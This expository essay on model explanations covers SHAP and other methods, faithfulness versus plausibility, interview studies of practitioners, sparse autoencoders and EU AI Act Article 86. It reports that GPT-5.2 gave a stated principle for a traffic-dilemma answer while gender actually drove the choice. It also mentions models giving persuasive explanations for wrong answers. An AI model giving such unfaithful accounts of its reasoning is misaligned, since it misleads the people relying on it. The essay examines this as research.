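# How Users' Ideas of a Good Explanation Shape Their Reception of Model Explanations

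## What a model explanation is, and what can make it good

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes an input, such as a person's age, schooling and working hours, and returns a category, a probability or, for a language model, text. Researchers call this output a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. A model trained on census records might return 0.50 for a particular man, meaning an estimated 50% chance that he earns more than $50,000 a year. The calculation can use thousands or billions of fitted values, and reading them would tell a person almost nothing about why the output was 0.50 rather than 0.20.

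A model explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a model produced an output or how the model works. Global explanations describe the model's behaviour as a whole, while local ones cover a single prediction. Some models are simple enough for a person to read directly. For the rest, developers use post-hoc methods, which run a second procedure over a finished model to explain it. Engineers, doctors, loan officers, regulators and rejected applicants are among the people who receive explanations, and all of them already have ideas about what an explanation is for and what the right answer would be.

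### The main forms of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature or word a score for its contribution to the output. The scores are usually drawn as a bar chart, though for text and images they often appear as highlighted words or regions. The best-known method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to get the scores for text. The simplest is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes.

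A generalized additive model, or GAM, needs no second procedure to explain its predictions. It sums one curve per feature, so a reader can plot the curve for age, find the man's age on it and read off what age adds to his prediction.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), a rejected applicant learns that the bank would have approved his loan had his income been above $3,000. Counterfactuals are short and easy to act on, but one rejection usually has several, and the bank picks which to show. In another of the paper's examples, the bank shows a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size and withholds an equally true one about gender.

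Natural-language reasons are free text that justifies an output. A system may write them before, after or together with its prediction. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Sun points out that researchers introduced it mainly to improve the answers. Its use as an explanation was secondary.

### The additive form

SHAP charts and GAM curves share one formula:

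f(x) = base value + sum of feature contributions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the base value in SHAP as the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the features. In an invented example, the average prediction in the census data is 0.24. For one man, a university degree contributes +0.20, long working hours +0.11 and his young age −0.05, so the model's prediction for him is 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.50.

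In a GAM these contributions come straight off the curves, and fifty hours a week adds the same amount for everybody. SHAP has to produce such numbers for models that may not be additive at all. It starts from the base value, reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The movement can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose that in our model long hours count for much more when the person also has a degree:

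| Feature | Degree revealed before hours | Hours revealed before degree | Average (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | +0.14 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| Long hours | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Age | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The chart shows only the last column. It splits the combined effect of the degree and the hours into two separate bars, which hides that they work together. A man with the same hours and no degree would get a different number for his hours. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) worked out this relation in general in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. If the model is a GAM without interactions between features, the version of SHAP that the popular software approximates recovers its curves exactly. When a model does have interactions, SHAP includes them in the single-feature scores.

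These Shapley values add up to 0.50 whether or not the man earns over $50,000, so they are no evidence that the prediction is right. They also don't show how the prediction would change if he worked five hours less. Bordt and von Luxburg show that, contrary to a common belief, Shapley values carry no information about how the model behaves near the input. The values also depend on how the idea is applied to the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several methods and finds that they give very different results. Some assign non-zero scores to features that the model never uses.

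Most importantly, a contribution describes the model's behavior, not cause and effect in the world. The +0.20 is how the model's output responds to the entry "degree". It does not mean that the degree raised this man's pay, or that a degree would raise anyone else's, since the model may be using schooling as a stand-in for family background or for the city he lives in. Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions a rejected applicant might ask: why the system denied him credit, and why he is not credit-worthy. An attribution chart can answer only the first, but readers easily take it as an answer to the second. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables, believing that they have given a transparent rationale, and managers who then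 ask what would happen if they intervened. Training does not guarantee a correct reading, since data scientists misread SHAP charts too.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used or did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept conflating the two. They considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the real basis of a risk score.

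*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. In a traffic dilemma, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model's answer was to continue straight, and its stated reason was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, its answer was to swerve into the men. The stated principle would have given the same answer both times, so the explanation reads well but omits gender, the factor that changed the answer.

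Nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need one. Testers therefore intervene on the input or the model. Two tests are common for explanations that highlight words. To test sufficiency, testers keep only the highlighted words and check whether the prediction stays the same. To test comprehensiveness, they delete those words and check whether the prediction changes. The two tests can conflict. If a film review contains "superb" and "excellent", either of which is enough for a positive prediction, an explanation that highlights only "superb" does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "excellent" remains after the deletion. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that standard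 tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In their view, this happens because the general demand for accuracy leaves open whether an explanation claims that these words were enough or that the model needed them, not because of measurement error. They conclude that the tester has to choose between these claims according to the purpose at hand.

A cruder check, which catches the worst cases, is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation method's output changes. If it stays the same, the method explains nothing about that model, according to a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues cited in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). For methods that pass this check, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

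Plausibility, by contrast, depends on the reader and cannot be measured without one. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees its flawed reasoning. They also object to the usual shortcut of scoring an explanation by its overlap with one written by a human annotator. In a task such as spotting hate speech, annotators with different backgrounds give different labels and different reasons, so using a single reference makes one person's reasons the standard. Explanations that overlap more with human reasons can also be less accurate about the model. In Sun's comparison of highlighting methods, the type that links pairs of phrases did best on most properties but showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

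### What the reader brings

If plausibility depends on the reader, the reader's prior beliefs matter. Three kinds of belief need to be distinguished because they affect the reading in different ways.

A prior conception of explanation quality is what a person believes a good explanation must contain or achieve before seeing one. A reader who thinks that explaining means giving causes will read the +0.20 in the chart as the effect of schooling on pay. Someone who expects a full account of the mechanism will ask how schooling and hours combine, and will find too little detail in the chart. A third person, who wants grounds for an appeal, will have no use for either reading.

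Another is a belief about how well the model performs, which is part of the user's mental model, their working idea of how the system behaves and why. A user who thinks the system is nearly always right may glance at the chart for confirmation, while one who has just watched it fail may search it for what went wrong. Researchers use the term "expectation violation" when an output, or the level of accuracy, differs from what the user expected.

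The remaining one concerns the right answer to the task and the right reasons for it. A loan officer who is sure that an applicant is a bad risk may approve of any chart that ends in a rejection. This is belief bias, which means judging an explanation or prediction by one's own beliefs about the answer instead of by what is shown about the model. The same knowledge also has a legitimate use, because only someone who knows which features ought to matter can notice from an attribution chart that the model has relied on the wrong ones.

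Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) reached a similar division from observation in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They had 26 people think aloud while making decisions about incomes and short biographies with a model's help, and found three kinds of intuition: about the outcome, the features and the limitations of AI. The first two are beliefs about the task, and the third is a belief about performance. Their scheme leaves out ideas of what an explanation should be, probably because they studied how people reach decisions and not what people ask of explanations. Their participants were also unusual in that 73% had often used machine-learning tools or called themselves experts.

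### How researchers measure reception

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is with a questionnaire, in which participants rate how satisfied they are with the explanation (whether it is clear, complete and helpful) and how much they trust the system. These ratings mostly measure the explanation's plausibility.

Forward prediction asks for a performance. The participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict what the model will output. Because people can often guess without help, a careful study compares accuracy with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

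normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors get 80% right without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of related questions, the models' explanations of their answers gave gains of 11% to 37%, although between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The predictors were also language models, so the result shows that the explanations contain usable information about the model's behaviour, but not whether a human reader would be able to use it.

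Reliance is how people use a model's output when they make a decision. Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, while appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. A study needs to measure both reliance and decision accuracy, because people can be equally accurate while relying on the model differently. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Anna accepts every output and makes 80 correct decisions. Ben overrides the model on 15 of its 20 errors, but also on 15 of the cases it got right, so he makes 65 + 15 = 80 correct decisions too. Anna over-relies on all 20 errors, and Ben on 5.

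The measures also disagree in actual studies. Chen and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which design features that made people slow down and think improved their reliance but worsened their experience. Herrewijnen and colleagues also review several recent studies in which people found a language model's explanation persuasive even though the answer was wrong, an effect that one group of researchers calls adversarial helpfulness. A satisfaction score alone also can't distinguish an informative explanation from a placebic one, which has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the reason.

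Good decisions do not show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would give a false account of the model's reasoning.

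### Everyday explanation and the fit with a mental model

Philosophers and psychologists had studied how people explain things to each other long before researchers tried to explain classifiers. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from that literature and criticized researchers in explainable AI for relying mostly on their own intuition of a good explanation. He describes explanations as contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. If a program that sorts pictures of arthropods labels one a spider, "It has eight legs" explains why it didn't choose beetle, but not why it didn't choose octopus, since an octopus also has eight legs. Explanations are also selected, in that people expect one or two causes out of very many, and cognitive biases influence which causes are chosen. They are social too, as part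 of a conversation in which the speaker relies on what they think the listener believes. Miller adds that citing causes works better for people than citing probabilities.

An attribution chart fits Miller's account poorly. It does contain a contrast, since it accounts for the difference between 0.50 and the average of 0.24, but few readers will have had the average person in mind when they asked. It may also list every feature, it looks the same to every reader, and its numbers are statistical. However, Miller's account describes what people look for and accept in an explanation, and selection influenced by bias does not ensure accuracy. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also reports that the philosopher Ruben doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive, and thinks older theories could handle it even if it were.

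Martens and colleagues propose that a good AI explanation is one that fits well with the mental model of the person who receives it. The fit depends on who that person is, what they want from the system and the circumstances, so the researchers regard "good explanation" as an ill-defined problem that no single algorithm will solve. Their definition accounts well for why the same chart can help an engineer but confuse an applicant.

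It is less clear what it requires when the user's mental model is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a credit officer believes that income is the only reason to reject an applicant. He receives a SHAP chart with twenty features, cannot make sense of it, and ignores a model that would have improved his lending. An explanation that mentioned only income would have fitted his beliefs but been unfaithful to the model. In the reverse case, also from the paper, a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation does not contradict what she already thinks.

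"Fit" could mean agreeing with what the recipient believes, or starting from those beliefs in order to correct them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the second approach for robots, called model reconciliation, which tailors the explanation to what the person thinks the robot's model is. Martens and colleagues do not say outright which meaning they intend. But they list unfaithfulness as a separate defect, and they fault an explanation for clashing with the user's mental model only when the reason for the clash is unclear, so they seem to allow a clash that the explanation accounts for. A study that scored explanations only on agreement would rank the income-only version above the true one.

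## How NLP and machine-learning practitioners define a good explanation

Loan officers and applicants rarely choose the explanations they receive. An engineer or researcher has usually picked the method, looked at some of its output and judged it good enough to pass on, so their existing idea of a good explanation affects many other people. Several research groups have interviewed these specialists about what makes an explanation good. The specialists often name the same qualities but test for them in different ways.

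### Faithful and simple

The most direct evidence from natural language processing (NLP) comes from *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Dhaini, Müller and colleagues approached 94 specialists and interviewed 15 over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees worked in nine countries. Ten had industry jobs, mostly as data scientists, and five were university researchers, although these figures are nine and six in the paper's limitations section. The questions, which they received in advance, covered what "explainability" means, what makes an explanation good, and whether the methods they used were sufficient for their goals.

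The interviewees had no common definition. Seven used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ten linked explainability to the reasons for an output, whatever happens inside the model, and ten linked interpretability to the model's inner workings. The industry practitioners used simpler and more uniform terms than the academics, perhaps because academics have read more of the competing definitions. The definition matters in practice because a short list of influential words may be enough for someone who wants reasons for an output, but someone who wants to understand the model's inner workings would learn very little from it.

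Practitioners agreed more about what makes an explanation useful. They said it should be faithful, so that "it actually reflects what the model does", as one academic put it, and easy to understand, for instance by naming the features that mattered most. Some also wanted help with debugging, such as a pointer to the data samples behind a wrong decision.

The two main requirements, simplicity and faithfulness, follow from how the interviewees used explanations. Most wanted to justify outputs to someone else, often a client who was afraid to rely on a system without explanations, so the justification had to be simple enough for that person to follow. Several also wanted to find out why a model had gone wrong, and an engineer who trusts an unfaithful explanation while debugging will fix the wrong thing. The two requirements can conflict when the model is complicated, as in the SHAP chart that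 didn't show how a degree and long hours interacted. Dhaini and colleagues consider faithfulness more critical and expect laypeople to care more about simplicity, but they interviewed no laypeople.

Eleven of the 15 interviewees (73%) said their methods were insufficient. All of them used SHAP or LIME. LIME, another feature attribution method, removes words from a text at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights become the word scores. Dhaini and colleagues do not tally the reasons for the dissatisfaction, but the likely causes are among the ten obstacles that interviewees, mainly those from industry, described elsewhere in the interview. They had no agreed way to evaluate an explanation and no benchmark for comparing two methods. Explanations that made sense to the engineer confused project partners and clients. The methods needed a lot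 of memory and time, and became infeasible for large language models. Some of the software had no maintainer, and results were worse for languages other than English.

Only some of these are complaints about what the explanations contain. An engineer who finds the LIME software slow counts as dissatisfied, just like one who suspects that it highlights the wrong words, so the 73% doesn't measure how bad the explanations were. A larger survey seems more favorable. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 26 said explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately. The two results are compatible, because a method can help and still fall short of what its user wanted. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

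The survey is more informative about how people check explanations. Of the 34 respondents, who could choose several answers, fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, thirteen ran sanity checks, twelve used quantitative metrics and four ran user studies. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it, and fifteen said they did not know how to check quality.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. One remedy that Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees proposed was to add human-written explanations to datasets as the correct answers for evaluation, but this has the same weakness. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports 42 interviews, in which a few practitioners distrusted explanation tools because the explanations did not always make sense. Their distrust may well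 be justified, and one of them cited published research to support it. But an explanation can also fail to make sense because it accurately describes a model whose behaviour makes no sense.

Dhaini and colleagues found little difference between industry and academia apart from terminology. Both groups used SHAP and LIME, valued faithfulness, and mainly wanted to justify outputs. But the study included only five academics, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

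### Roles and audiences

Among machine-learning practitioners in general, the definition of a good explanation depends much more on who will read it. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, and sorted the definitions into four overlapping categories: transparency and trust, understanding and improving decisions, insight into the model, and safety and bias reduction.

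The definitions tended to match people's jobs. A safety expert in the car industry wanted explainability addressed at every stage of development, from requirements to testing. One data scientist saw it as a debugging tool and a way to justify decisions. A software architect who worked on autonomous driving was the only one to define it by the absence of bias against people, which is a central concern for those who judge explanations ethically. But the sample contained only one safety expert and one person responsible for AI ethics, so these answers may reflect the individuals as much as their jobs.

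The practitioners also adapted their explanations to the audience. Data scientists used SHAP or LIME for technical and legal readers, but had no standard method for end users and improvised with dashboards, plots and what-if rules. The most common challenge, named by ten of the 14, was communicating with non-technical people. The safety expert thought that describing the algorithm's inner workings could overwhelm users, and suggested giving them understandable measures of robustness and performance. These measures do not explain any output, but they help users who only want to know how much to rely on the system. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly concede that faithfulness may not be required when the user's only goal is to decide whether to rely on a particular output.

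An explanation can meet both of the NLP specialists' requirements, faithfulness and clarity, and still be harmful. Nine of the 14 practitioners said they had to weigh explainability against security or privacy. One described a system that detects car-insurance fraud. If the insurer explained in detail why a claim looked fraudulent, fraudsters could use the explanation to get the next claim past the system.

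Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and distinguished three roles that help sort these differences. Model builders design, develop and test the model. Model breakers know the subject, the product or the law, and look for ways the model falls short. Model consumers use its output to make decisions.

Builders wanted explanations they could depend on, and many felt uneasy about LIME and SHAP. A data scientist in finance found that LIME's results varied widely with the random seed. SHAP was consistent, but he pointed out that its scores were still estimates. Another builder, a consultant, said that the most important features in a model were usually banal and that the interesting ones came fifth or sixth. An explanation cut to the top three features for simplicity would leave out the ones he was looking for.

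The breakers mainly asked whether the model's reasons were acceptable. Domain experts checked that the features made sense in their field. In heavily regulated industries, auditors worked with builders on a document explaining each feature and why using it posed no legal risk, sometimes before a model existed.

According to the interviews, consumers wanted explanations they could act on. A data scientist in healthcare said that a ranking of 200 features was useless to a doctor, as was a top ten that the doctor could do nothing about. His team needed many discussions to find out which factors to show. Bank representatives wanted to know what would get a declined loan approved, because they had an interest in granting more loans.

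In some cases the content of the explanation hardly mattered. A few interviewees implied that simply including one reassured other teams and users that somebody had been careful. A placebic explanation, which gives no real information, might do that equally well.

Hong and colleagues' account of the breakers and consumers is mostly second-hand. Seventeen of their 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and only one was a physician. The study is fairly good evidence of what builders think the other groups want, but weaker evidence of what those groups would have said themselves.

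### Researchers who study the inside of a model

Interpretability researchers want to know how a model computes its output, and many use sparse autoencoders. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in which a single number can help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

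Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of this technique. Unlike the interviews, the survey shows the standards they apply to published work, not what individual researchers believe. They argue that researchers need to distinguish several claims about a feature, three of which concern its quality as an explanation or a tool. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on enthusiastic film reviews and labels it "praise".

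Semantic interpretability concerns whether a feature's label, such as "praise", predicts when the feature will be active. A few selected examples are weak evidence of this. A better test uses new texts, including difficult ones such as a sarcastic "superb", and checks that the label does not fit other features just as well. The survey also cites work by Heap and others in which some common measures failed the randomisation check because, in several settings, models with random weights scored about as well as trained ones.

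Behavioural utility is whether a feature helps with a task, such as classifying reviews or making the model write more positively, and does so better than the alternatives. Features often do not outperform the alternatives. In one benchmark for controlling a model's response language, a method that edited the activations directly scored 84.5, while a similar method that used sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Usefulness can also depend on details unrelated to the feature, such as the prompt template. For sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the gain on a standard film-review test was 37 points with one template and 3 with another.

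Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires that the model itself uses the feature when it reaches its answer. Researchers usually test this by editing the feature and watching the output, but a sparse autoencoder does not capture everything in the activations, and a careless edit also deletes whatever it missed. If h is the original list of numbers, z the strengths of the features, D the dictionary, b a constant and e the part that the autoencoder missed, then

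h = b + Dz + e

An edit that changes the feature strengths from z to z′ and keeps e gives

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

so any change in the output comes from the edited features and not from the loss of e.

Even when editing a model's activations changes its answer, the edit may not reveal how the model normally reaches that answer. In a case the survey takes from Makelov et al. (2024), researchers edited a direction in the activations that combined two parts: one that was correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the answer by passing a signal from the first part to the second, a route the model had not used before. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does use may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer, much as deleting "superb" changes little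 in a review that also contains "excellent".

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature can remain useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation fails. Separating the two sets a stricter standard of faithfulness than most engineers apply. Engineers usually accept that a highlighted word mattered if deleting it changes the prediction, but interpretability researchers also want to know what the model did with the word and whether it does the same when nobody intervenes. Simplicity matters less to these researchers because their readers are usually other researchers rather than clients.

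### Judging explanations that a model writes

Many current systems generate explanations in plain language, and the people who evaluate these explanations look for different qualities in them. Before building the evaluation tool described in *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI practitioners and researchers: five research scientists at large technology companies, two PhD students and two professors. The tool is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can give reasons for their answers. Three of the nine interviewees had never had to evaluate explanations directly and drew on related work, such as judging translations or summaries.

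The interviewees said that the definition of a good explanation depends on the task. Five named factualness as a useful criterion. Others mentioned relevance, logical consistency, clarity and the presence of important context. This list does not include faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and a factual explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, GPT-5.2's explanation in the traffic dilemma was factual about the numbers but omitted gender.

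Industry and academic researchers evaluated explanations differently. The industry researchers almost always had another model score them, because they needed results quickly and could rarely afford human annotators. The academics were more willing to pay for human judgment. One professor typically has people annotate a small part of the data and compares their judgments with the automated scores. Both groups found the scores hard to interpret. One interviewee said he trusted a score if it agreed with his own judgment. This is sensible if he knows the right answer, but otherwise it risks belief bias.

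An example from the finished tool shows how far such scores can diverge. Asked about the relationship between a cow and a sheep in a picture, a model wrongly answered that it was symbiotic, when the correct answer was competitive. Its explanation received full marks (1.00) for mentioning the relevant things in the image, since it named both animals. It scored only 0.33 for claims that the image supported. A third score, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. The explanation supported "symbiotic" at 0.915 but "competitive" at 0.995, which gives

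contrastiveness = 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48

when the other options are close to zero. All three scores compare the text with the image or with the possible answers. An explanation that had nothing to do with how the model decided could do well on every one of them.

### One word chart, several grades

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A reviewer gives a film two stars out of five and writes, "Superb acting, but I checked my watch twice". A model estimates an 84% probability that the review is positive. The attribution chart starts from a base value of 0.50 and adds +0.38 for "superb", +0.04 for "acting", −0.05 for "but", −0.01 for "watch" and −0.02 for "twice". The remaining words get zero. No study showed people this chart, so the grades below are based on each group's stated criteria.

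An NLP practitioner would like the chart's simplicity, because one word accounts for nearly all of the output. She might check the chart's faithfulness by deleting "superb", and would probably be satisfied if the output fell to around 0.50. The chart would help her debug the model by showing that the model does not capture the point about the watch, but she would be uncomfortable using the chart to justify the output to a client.

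A machine-learning practitioner who serves clients would ask whether the client can understand "+0.38". He might also worry about who else will see the chart. If a website ranks films by these predictions, a dishonest distributor could learn from the chart which word to plant in fake reviews.

A practitioner would test an explanation by running the method again. If they used LIME and a new random seed made "acting" the highest-ranked word, they would reject the explanation.

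For a breaker, such as an editor who has read thousands of film reviews, the chart succeeds because it exposes a flaw in the model. She knows that checking one's watch means boredom, and the chart shows that the model gave it almost no weight. If she judged the chart by whether its reasons made sense to her, she would wrongly reject the explanation instead of the model.

A cinema manager deciding whether to keep showing the film is a consumer, and would learn little that he could act on.

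An interpretability researcher would say the chart describes the input and output but leaves out everything in between. She would look for a feature such as "praise" and test whether the model normally uses it to reach this prediction.

Someone who evaluates written explanations would need the chart as a sentence, perhaps "The review is positive because it calls the acting superb." The claim about the acting is accurate to the review, but the explanation would lose marks for omitting the watch, which is important context. The NLP practitioner would consider the omission correct, because the watch had almost no effect on the model's prediction.

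| Group | Purpose | Test of quality | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP practitioners and academics | Justify outputs, debug the model | Faithful to the model and easy to follow | It misstates what the model relied on, or the client cannot follow it |
| Machine-learning practitioners who serve clients | Build trust, meet legal demands, improve the model | Suits the intended audience | It confuses non-technical readers or helps people cheat the system |
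| Model builders | Test, compare and repair models | Gives stable results and shows why a case went wrong | The scores change from run to run |
| Model breakers | Check the model against the subject, the product and the law | Lets them see whether the model's reasons are acceptable | A bad or unlawful reason stays hidden |
| Model consumers | Make decisions and defend them | Names relevant factors they can act on | It is accurate but no use for the decision |
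| Interpretability researchers | Find out how the model computes | Separate tests of meaning, mechanism and usefulness | Success on one test serves as proof of another |
| Evaluators of written explanations | Find bad explanations among thousands | Factual, relevant, consistent and complete | It sounds convincing but makes false claims or omits something important |

### Training or the task at hand

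Most of the evidence suggests that these differences come from what people are trying to do at the time rather than from their training. The data scientists Habiba and colleagues studied used one kind of explanation with engineers and another with customers, although their training was the same in both cases. Hong and colleagues stress that one person can be a builder, a breaker and a consumer at once. The NLP specialists in industry and academia mostly wanted to justify outputs, and they asked for the same qualities. In the ExCritique interviews, industry relied on automated scores while academics were more open to human annotators, but this difference had more to do with time and money than with education.

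Training seems to matter more for what a person can check than for which test they apply. Dhaini and colleagues mention an NLP engineer trying to interpret explanations of a model that works on medical texts. He can apply the same test as a doctor, but he doesn't know which highlighted terms ought to matter. Builders also told Hong and colleagues that they had trouble working out what their coworkers did not know.

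This reading is tentative because people usually train for the tasks they later perform, and none of the interviewers assigned the tasks. Some samples also combine different kinds of training. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) draws on 26 healthcare and policy practitioners who had all used tools such as LIME and SHAP, and 14 of them were both doctors and researchers. It is unclear whether those 14 people's definitions of a good explanation come from their medical training or their experience with the tools. Separating the effects of training and task would require an experiment that gives the same people different tasks and gives people with different training the same task.

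The samples are also too small and too selective for precise figures. Even if Dhaini and colleagues' 15 interviewees had been a random sample, 11 dissatisfied people would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 89%. But most of the people approached did not take part, and the researchers warn against generalising from the percentages. Hong and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and referrals, as did Habiba and colleagues, who also showed their interviewees slides about explainability and requirements engineering immediately before the interview. The slides may have influenced the interviewees' definitions.

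Self-reports can also mislead because people can sincerely name faithfulness as their main requirement and never test for it, as about a quarter of the respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey admitted. The interviews are better evidence of what practitioners think a good explanation should be than of which explanations they would accept in their daily work.

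## Explanations judged as a matter of fairness

The practitioners in these interviews mostly wanted an explanation to be true to the model and easy to follow. A person turned down by a bank's model may accept that an explanation meets both standards and still ask what right the bank had to decide that way. Ethicists and legal scholars often start from this question. They want an explanation to justify the decision to the person it affects and give her enough information to contest it.

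### Reasons a person can contest

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt describes several questions that a person could ask if a system classes her as likely to reoffend: why she got that classification, how the developers trained the model and on which data, and why its use is morally or legally justified. An attribution chart answers the first question. Even a perfect description of the computation wouldn't answer the last, because it is about the court and the law as much as the model. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for information about the system and "transparency" for information about the people and organisations responsible for it.

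Mittelstadt describes a debate among philosophers about what a full explanation is. Causal theorists think it contains everything that caused the event, whoever is asking, and that a good explanation consists of the part that suits the audience. Pragmatists think there is no such ideal, and that what counts as a full explanation depends on what the person asking needs. The causal view can explain why an engineer and a doctor need different explanations, since they may need different parts of the same causal history. It has more trouble with a demand for justification, because even a complete list of causes doesn't include a reason why what happened was acceptable.

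Suppose a bank's model takes 0.15 off an applicant's score because of her postcode, and a chart shows this correctly. An engineer who sees the chart knows which feature to investigate. The applicant knows that her postcode lowered her score, but not why the bank thinks her address is a fair reason to refuse her, whether using it is legal, or how to appeal.

Suppose the bank instead writes that it refuses people with high debts because many of them default, and that the applicant can ask for a review. The policy is sensible, and she can dispute the figures. But if her postcode decided the case, the engineer would look for the problem in the wrong feature, and correcting her debt figures wouldn't change the result. An applicant who wants to contest a decision therefore still needs a faithful explanation. Other justifications make no claim about the computation. "A loan officer reviewed your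 case" can be true and matter a great deal to the applicant, but it is useless for debugging.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a one-day workshop where developers discussed these demands with lawyers and policymakers. Of the 33 participants, 15 developed machine-learning systems, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. Mixed groups tried to agree on a definition of explainability. Bhatt and colleagues summarise the resulting definitions as tools that help a stakeholder understand and, when necessary, contest the reasoning behind an outcome. One policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's internals without a clear objective.

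The participants' examples suggest that contesting a decision takes more than a good explanation. Participants expected that brokers and experienced applicants would use explanations from a rental application tool to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being rejected. A government official who checks whether farmers comply with the rules will grow sceptical of a model if he can't override it in a particular case.

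However, Bhatt and colleagues point out that doctors and rental applicants can use their prior beliefs about the relevant attributes to challenge an intrusive one if the explanation names it. They also respond to the worry that people will use explanations to cheat, suggesting that if an explanation mainly encourages gaming, the model may be relying on unfair or unimportant attributes. This is plausible for rental applications but less so for the insurer's fraud detector, whose warning signs can be relevant.

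The roles at the workshop did not include people affected by such decisions, so the report, like the interviews with model builders, describes the needs of those affected second-hand.

### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act turns part of this conception into a legal right. The consolidated text of July 2026, which the European Commission publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, limits the right to decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the system) based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That list covers sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, but the article exempts one listed category, critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

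The deployer then owes that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The article requires more than an attribution chart, which doesn't describe the system's role in the bank's procedure, but less than the ethicists want, because it doesn't oblige the deployer to justify the decision and doesn't mention contesting it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. The right also depends partly on whether the person sees the decision as harmful, because the article includes the words "that they consider".

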